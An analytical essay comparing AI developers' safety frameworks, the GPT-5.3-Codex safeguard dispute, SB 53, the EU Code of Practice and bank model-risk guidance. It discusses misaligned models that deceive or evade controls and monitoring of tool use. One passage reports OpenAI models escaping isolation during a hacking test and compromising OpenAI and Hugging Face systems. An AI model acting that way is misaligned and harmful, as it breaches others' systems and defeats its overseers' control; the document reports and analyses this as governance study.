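The scale has only two steps, so most of the decision depends on the word "sufficiently". OpenAI promises to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but does not promise to publish it. In September 2026 it concluded that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and account monitoring,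 should catch much of the rest. OpenAI judged the combined safeguards sufficient, but it has not published a threshold that readers could compare with the 91.5 per cent.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the new text as an improvement, with "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimisation means. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague" because it left unclear how much assurance would be enough. The Astra figures suggest that the critic was right about the wording, but they also show that OpenAI measures its safeguards and publishes some of the results.

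### Who decides, and who can check

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and may act without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

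Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Its standard for the most dangerous capabilities is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic presents this as a recommendation to the whole industry.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "Critical Capability Levels". The April 2026 version added lower, "tracked" levels, which trigger a process of assessment and mitigation that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls "proportionate". Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Under the February 2025 version, the company's own councils approved the response when a model came close to a critical level.

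| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Critical levels and, since April 2026, lower tracked levels |
| Operative words | "sufficiently minimize" | "strong argument" | "in proportion to their severity" |
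| Final decision | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils (2025 version) |
| Outside check | Third-party tests, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available | Published outside review in defined cases | Notice to governments of serious unmitigated risk, as an aim (2025 version) |

Anthropic makes the most definite commitment to outside review. It must obtain a public review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information.

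The first large test of outside review came in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The outside review was useful because a company is unlikely to publish such a disagreement on its own. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The public can therefore learn that an expert disagrees with the company but cannot judge which of them is right.

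### Marginal risk and the behaviour of rivals

A developer can defend releasing a dangerous model by arguing that its marginal risk is small, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing tools or rival models. This argument is often good, for example when a library book contains the same instructions and a model's refusal to give them would protect nobody.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose that an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success in a given year, and that each new model raises the chance by a fifth. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous model, but after five releases the chance is about 2.5 per cent. OpenAI prevents this drift in its lower biological threshold by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons.

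Fixed baselines help to decide when a model is dangerous, but OpenAI judges its safeguards partly against a baseline that changes as other companies release models. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from those models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A separate clause on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Before making the adjustment, it must rigorously confirm the release, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

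These conditions become easier to meet as a rival's safeguards get weaker. If a rival offers a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective, and one more source of the same help may add little to overall risk. Public acknowledgement is the firmest condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. But the framework requires it only when OpenAI invokes the clause, not when the group considers baseline risk in its ordinary work, which could lead to much the same result.

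The argument that a release adds no risk also fails when several developers make it at once. Suppose that a serious attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year if neither of two developers releases its model, and a 2 per cent chance if one or both do. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk given the other's, but the two releases together quadruple the risk.

Anthropic defends considering what rivals do by arguing that one developer cannot solve this problem alone. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but any developer that considers itself careful can make it, and none can judge its own carefulness neutrally.

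Anthropic's framework sets some procedural requirements for arguments based on marginal risk. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk while the industry-wide danger is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to bring about regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report, though the company's executives will usually be the first to judge whether the role was major.

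Anthropic has also promised to be stricter in some competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions. These promises bind Anthropic less when it has poor information, and it concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether they apply. One secretive competitor is enough to prevent it from knowing that all of them are safe. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. In it, the company warned only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

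### Moving the threshold

A developer can also avoid a safeguard by interpreting the threshold narrowly or rewriting it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how technical such a change can be. A model or trend meets it if AI could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

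In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI had made it much faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools restored it, the tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met because the observed rate had not changed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect acceleration. This reasoning depends on the shortage lasting. If chips became plentiful, progress would double at once, and the safeguards would be due with no time to prepare them.

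Despite the narrower wording, Anthropic soon reported that it had met the threshold. In a stock market filing of 10 November 2026, it said this was "based on what we expect from future models", as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerns the company's research as a whole and the earlier statement concerns a single model. The difference matters because the duty to obtain an outside review depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold.

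### Rewriting the promise

The most thorough way to lower a safeguard is to change the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced this with one set of measures that it plans to carry out whatever others do and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. It aims to follow the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a commitment to pause as a feature of the old policy.

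Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its main reason, and added that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the firmer promise before anything had forced it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, argues that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. This is a fair description of the old text, and it means that people who had read the policy as binding had misjudged it.

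In return, Anthropic took on duties to disclose more. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, sets public safety goals and grades itself against them, and accepts the outside reviews described above. These duties make a bad decision easier to notice but do not forbid one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company could still act cautiously under the looser policy, but it could also end the pause by its own decision.

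OpenAI had to change its framework under pressure. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, and that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not yet set a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while smaller ones continued.

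The large run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so the duty to halt was never clearly in force. OpenAI did slow down, however, and at considerable expense. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

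The wording of a framework became a legal question in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first High model in cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply.

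The dispute concerned safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend and might deceive people or evade controls. A table in OpenAI's framework lists each threshold with its associated risk and required safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk description in the neighbouring column refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

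OpenAI said that the extra safeguards are necessary only when both capabilities are present. The Midas Project considered High cybersecurity capability enough to require them. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model.

Part of the framework supports OpenAI's position. The description of the risk, which explains why the safeguard exists, refers to two capabilities together. The entry for long-range autonomy also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, which suggests that OpenAI had the combination in mind.

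An appendix to OpenAI's framework suggests that a model's lack of autonomy does not remove the requirement for misalignment safeguards. The appendix lists the claims OpenAI can use to show that these safeguards are sufficient, and one of them is that the model cannot act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, there would be no reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must make this case for every High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use, and that the case can be short if tests show that the model cannot act alone for long.

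On this reading, the two sides were closer than they appeared, because OpenAI could have met the requirement with good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. They disagreed about the burden of proof. The Midas Project's interpretation requires OpenAI to demonstrate safety before using the model widely, while OpenAI's lets it proceed unless it finds that the model has this autonomy. The requirement also depends on large-scale internal use, which outsiders cannot observe, so a complaint based on a public release was hard to prove.

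### A duty to follow one's own framework

The dispute over wording has legal consequences because of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers, defined by computing power and revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general enforces the law, so the Midas Project could file a complaint but could not sue under it. No decision on the complaint is known.

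To decide whether OpenAI had complied, a court would have had to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote. It might have resolved the ambiguity against OpenAI as the drafter, as courts often do with standard contracts, but OpenAI could have replied that it had no fair notice of the stricter meaning. To decide whether OpenAI had misled the public, the court would have had to consider an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, a defence that ambiguous wording makes easier.

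SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague safety frameworks. A company that promises to run a named test before every release breaks the law if it skips that test, but a company that promises "appropriate" testing can argue that the testing it did was appropriate. The law does not stop a company from weakening its framework, though the company must publish and justify important changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal commitments separate from their broader ones. In May 2026 OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its duties under SB 53 and EU rules, and said that the older Preparedness Framework would also cover practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The separation has ordinary reasons, since the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. But it may also let a company break its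 more ambitious promises without breaking the law, unless it misleads the public about how it manages the risk.

A later incident made the disputed safeguard look more important. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The incident doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but it was the kind of internal failure that misalignment safeguards should prevent.

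OpenAI then disclosed that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The requirement depends on general capability, so it applies even if no one has found that the model has long-range autonomy. For its strongest models, OpenAI has in effect moved close to the Midas Project's position, but it has not accepted that it broke its earlier promise.

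### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models are not the only judges of what is proportionate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

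Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes a framework that defines its own levels of risk and explains which it would accept. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The method resembles the companies' own frameworks, which also let each company choose how much risk to accept. But a signatory must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and the Office can challenge the reasoning. The Commission can enforce the underlying duties from August 2026.

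The recitals include two principles that can conflict. The proportionality principle matches the depth of assessment, and especially the detail of documents, to the systemic risk, and lets a provider reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. A provider with little evidence of danger might cite it to ask for a light assessment. The AI Office could respond with the precautionary principle, under which signatories should consider where capabilities and adoption are heading as well as the harm recorded so far.

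The code also gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. For example, a provider may skip the independent external evaluation it would otherwise need. The provider must have enough information about the reference model, have no good reason to think that model's risks unacceptable, and find no materially new route to harm. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick tests of capability.

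Under OpenAI's rival-release clause, a competitor's unsafe release can justify weaker safeguards. The EU code allows comparison only with a model whose risks appear acceptable. The provider must also know that model well, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed product. The comparison lets providers avoid duplicating work without allowing the most careless company to lower the standard.

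A provider could still game the comparison by releasing a series of models, each "similarly safe" to the last, whose negligible margins may add up. The quick tests may also miss an important ability. Both problems are easier to control if the provider always compares each new model with a fully assessed one.

Small providers can use simplified ways to comply and ask the AI Office for help. The code generally simplifies their reporting, but they are still expected to manage systemic risks. It therefore gives less support than one might think to the argument that a small developer may test a dangerous model less thoroughly.

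### A framework that leaves the level to its user

The best-known American framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which is for organisations of every kind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published it in January 2023. It groups risk management under four headings: govern (assigning responsibility), map (working out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (testing the system) and manage (deciding what to do about the risks found).

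NIST's framework deliberately "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because tolerance depends on the organisation, the use, and the applicable laws and norms. Two banks can both follow the framework even if one accepts a single wrongful refusal per hundred loan applications and the other accepts ten. The main limit is its advice that organisations should safely stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present.

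That freedom makes sense in voluntary guidance, but some states have attached legal benefits to following the guidance. Under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company can defend itself if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law, as originally passed, went further by presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's requirements. One requirement was a risk programme, which the company could base on NIST's framework. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

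Such provisions reward an organisation for having a procedure, however much risk that procedure leads it to accept. The Texas version has a useful safeguard, because a company must have found the problem itself and so gains nothing from a risk programme that fails to detect problems. Colorado's presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could have argued that a well-documented risk tolerance was unreasonable. Neither state asked NIST to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

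### Giving the judgement to a government body

Some developers now argue that others should judge their safety. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation on behalf of Anthropic, which he leads. OpenAI has called for public institutions to evaluate models before release.

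Members of the US Congress had made three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They divide the burden differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a slow regulator would delay the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, which leaves more of the initial judgement with developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others.

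The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft circulated by Anthropic would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator would find that difficult with evidence like METR's, which supported several interpretations and concerned a danger that was still developing. If a developer must get approval first, the same uncertainty counts against release.

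Access to evidence matters as much as the power to decide. METR could study Anthropic's internal data because the company agreed to share it, and could publish only what the company did not redact. Evaluators with a legal right to be inside a laboratory would not need permission, but Congress would still have to decide how much of their findings to make public. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and until then company executives would still decide what is sufficient.

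## How financial supervisors scale their demands on AI models

Bank examiners already have the access to internal evidence that the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators in AI companies. They can read a bank's files, question its staff and come back a year later to see what has changed. US examiners have long used this access to check banks' models, including those that help decide who gets a loan. From 2011 to 2026, their main guidance scaled almost every demand to the risk of the model and the size of the bank. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

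On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. They kept the method for ranking models but narrowed the range of banks and models the guidance covers. They also told banks that ignoring the guidance would not in itself bring criticism.

### How a bank ranks its models

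A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, and rates the materiality of each. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the text of SR 26-2, treats materiality as a combination of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

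The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which comes from how the model is built and rises with complexity, poor data and heavy reliance on assumptions. A model can have high inherent risk and low materiality, or the reverse. For example, a bank might use a neural network to predict how much cash each branch will need, and a two-variable formula to price $5 billion of mortgages. The network has the higher inherent risk, but the formula is far more material, because a small error in it would affect every mortgage. SR 26-2 has no rule for combining inherent risk and materiality, so each bank devises its own.

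How closely a bank examines a model depends on whether it considers the model material. If it considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether it has become material. A material model needs thorough validation, in which validators check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The bank also keeps monitoring the model after launch. If a model predicted that 3 per cent of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank should consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

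Both texts also call for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing to get them corrected. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may have the expertise but lacks the independence and standing.

### What the agencies changed

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, according to size and use of models; the FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets | "Most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
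| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | "Complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Routine review | At least once a year for each model | Frequency depends on the model |
| Ignoring the guidance | No statement in the text | No supervisory criticism for that reason |

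The three agencies describe the $30 billion line differently. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to the limitations it discusses. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) comes closer to an exemption. It says the guidance "generally does not apply" to models at banks of $30 billion or less unless the bank has significant exposure to model risk. Under the joint text, a smaller bank can have such exposure because its models are numerous and complex or it does business outside traditional community banking.

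The promise that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance has been in the agencies' regulations since 2021, and SR 26-2 cites those regulations in a footnote. The footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's summary makes the same distinction by ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone".

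An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its main credit model must also explain why lending on an unvalidated model endangers the bank. This is easy once losses have risen, but much harder while the model still seems to work, which is when validation would do the most good.

The new definition of a model affects everyday lending. A bank that rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income is applying a fixed rule, which is not a model if nobody derived the 40 per cent from a statistical or financial theory. Scorecards are harder to classify. A scorecard might award 30 points for steady employment and 20 for a long credit history, and the bank might call this simple arithmetic because a clerk could add up the points in a spreadsheet. But if the points came from a statistical analysis of past borrowers, the design rests on statistical theory, and the better reading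 is that the scorecard is still a model. The bank could also argue that the scorecard is not "complex", a word the agencies added to the definition without explaining what it means.

### One credit model in two banks

Suppose two national banks, one with $25 billion in assets and the other with $40 billion, install the same machine-learning model to predict defaults on personal loans. The model neither generates text nor acts by itself, so the exclusion of generative and agentic AI does not apply. Each bank has $2 billion of loans that depend on the model.

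Under SR 11-7, examiners would have expected much the same from both banks. Each would list the model, have people independent of its developers validate it before use, and check at least once a year whether it still worked and whether the earlier validation was good enough. The smaller bank could do this with fewer people. In 2025 the OCC gave it some relief by clarifying that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually.

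The $40 billion bank is still among those for which the agencies wrote SR 26-2. It would struggle to call the model immaterial, because $2 billion of loans depend on the model and its purpose is to manage credit risk. If the bank validated the model carelessly anyway, an examiner would have to argue that the practice was unsafe.

The $25 billion bank can reasonably conclude that the guidance does not concern it. It has only one complex model, and personal lending is ordinary business for a community bank. The agencies assume that a bank of this size already has suitable internal controls.

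Yet the model matters more to the smaller bank. Suppose the model predicts a default rate of 3 per cent, but 5 per cent of the loans by value go bad, and each bank loses 60 cents on every defaulted dollar. The unexpected loss is $24 million at either bank. If each bank's annual profit is 1 per cent of its assets, the loss is about 10 per cent of the smaller bank's profit and 6 per cent of the larger one's. Total assets are a fair measure of how much harm a bank's failure would do to others, but they are a poor measure of how much the bank depends on one model. The exception for small banks with significant exposure could correct this, but each bank makes the first judgement about whether it has such exposure.

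On the same day, the OCC also rescinded a more specific text that had applied to both banks, its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. That guidance had an appendix on legal compliance as well as financial soundness.

If the banks replaced the model with a generative system that read applicants' bank statements and drafted a recommendation, their difference in size would no longer matter, because SR 26-2 would cover neither bank's system. It is less clear how the guidance applies to a mixed system, such as one where a generative model extracts each applicant's income from the statements and a statistical model turns it into a score. The statistical model is still in scope and its validators should check the quality of its inputs, so they would have to test the generative model too, at least for accuracy.

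### The argument over the change

In its press release, the OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and promote risk-based examination of banks of all sizes. The burden on a small bank can be considerable. Suppose it uses 15 models and pays an outside firm $30,000 to validate each one. Validating all of them every year costs $450,000 annually. If only three are material, and the bank validates those every year and the other twelve every three years, the average annual cost falls to $210,000.

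SR 11-7 never required full validation every year. It called for a yearly review, which could be brief, and let the depth and frequency of full validation vary with the model. The OCC had to clarify this, which suggests that some banks or examiners had treated a scaled expectation as a fixed one. A small bank that cannot predict what an examiner will accept has good reason to do so, because copying a much larger bank's schedule is the safest course. On this view, a fixed threshold of $30 billion helps small banks more than another reminder that the guidance is flexible.

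In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for larger retail banks, told the White House's science office that banks would adopt AI more widely if the government clarified how its guidance on models and outside suppliers applied to banks, non-banks and their service providers. Six months later the agencies clarified that their guidance did not cover generative AI.

Critics have focused on that exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. The agencies justified the exclusion by calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". This is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but a weaker one for withholding general principles, which make up almost all of SR 26-2.

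The agencies have a better defence, which is that much of the method assumes a model produces estimates that somebody can later compare with events. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has no default rate to check, and an examiner who insisted on the usual validation might receive extensive documentation that had little to do with the risk. The exclusion also does not free banks from controlling such systems. A footnote in SR 26-2 leaves it to the bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same argument.

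Politicians have since joined the critics. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. That complaint goes beyond SR 26-2, because if examiners need more evidence before they criticise anything, their surviving power to act against unsafe practices is also harder to use.

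### Examining generative AI without guidance

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request would let banks and critics comment before the agencies decided what to expect of banks. On 9 July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

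In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. By October they were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

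State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published a playbook for inspecting AI, with questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many small banks below the federal threshold may therefore still have to explain how they use AI, though examiners don't have to use the playbook.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework that its examiners may use for generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework bases a system's risk class on the potential consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may therefore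 be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

This example does not fit SR 26-2 well. Under that guidance, software that follows fixed rules, with no statistical or financial theory behind it, is not a model, and a simple model has a lower inherent risk than a complex one. A bank that followed only SR 26-2 could therefore leave the payment agent out of its inventory. The OCC's framework identifies the risk because it is based on what the software can do, which seems a better basis for systems that act rather than only estimate.

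*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the OCC framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Nearly every sentence in the framework about what a bank should do contains "may" or "could". Banks will probably still study it closely, as they did with SR 11-7, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

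### Singapore covers every firm and every kind of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, set a broader scope for its guidelines on AI risk, which it proposed in November 2025 and issued in final form on 7 October 2026. The guidelines exempt no financial institution and cover generative systems and agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists banks, insurers, capital markets intermediaries and payment companies among the firms the proposal covers.

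Singapore scales the measures instead of exempting firms. Under the November draft, firms were to apply the guidelines in a manner "commensurate with the size and nature of their activities" (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*). MAS expected the full set of measures from firms that had integrated AI into their business and only basic policies from the others (Sanganeria, *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*). It described the final version a little differently, saying that firms should decide how best to meet its expectations based on the nature and scale of their AI use (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

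If that wording is deliberate, it solves the problem of the $25 billion bank. Singapore would then require more of a payment company with thirty staff that lets an AI agent approve transactions than of a large insurer that uses AI only to summarise meetings. Under SR 26-2, the payment company's small size would count in its favour before anybody considered what the agent did. A drawback of Singapore's approach is that even a firm with hardly any AI must establish that fact.

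MAS reported "strong support" among respondents to its consultation for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities and financial firms in Asia, backed the objective of responsible adoption in its response. Firms are likely to favour a standard that lets them make the first judgement, so their support is weak evidence that the standard protects customers. It does suggest that a standard can cover every firm without provoking the industry, provided it demands little of light users.

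The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is phasing in its expectations of firms. Those on oversight and risk management systems begin in October 2027, and those on staff capability and on controls over an AI system's life begin a year later. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 firms helped develop. MAS has applied its general principles to agentic AI and intends to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs.

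Neither MAS guidelines nor SR 26-2 is law, but how well a firm observes MAS guidelines can affect the supervisor's overall assessment of its risk. US examiners may not judge a firm riskier solely because it does not comply with SR 26-2.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and EU insurers

Canada's federal financial supervisor will also apply its model guideline to every institution it regulates, from the largest banks to small insurers. It finalised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. The definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Each institution assigns its models a risk rating and scales its controls to that rating and to its own size and complexity. A small insurer therefore has to rate its AI models, but may find that most of them need little control.

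The United Kingdom's approach falls between those of Canada and the United States. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks, including most small ones, use standard formulas and are outside its scope, though they may choose to follow its principles. Permission to use internal models is a better indicator of model risk than total assets, because a bank that calculates its capital with its own models depends on them. But this criterion still leaves out a small bank that uses standard formulas for its capital and a bought-in AI model for every loan.

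For banks within its scope, SS1/23 is stricter than the US guidance, SR 26-2, about how they rank models. Under SS1/23, banks should place models in tiers by materiality and complexity, and have someone objective and informed check periodically that the tiers are still right. Under SR 26-2, banks should watch whether an immaterial model becomes material, but they do not need a second opinion on the original ranking.

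In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisory authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as software that handles motor claims. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new duties. Insurers should first assess each system's impact, including how many customers it affects and how autonomously it works, and then choose governance measures in proportion. The claims software is therefore exempt from the Act's high-risk duties but still subject to a scaled set of expectations. In most other industries, a provider whose system leaves the high-risk class has no comparable supervisor.

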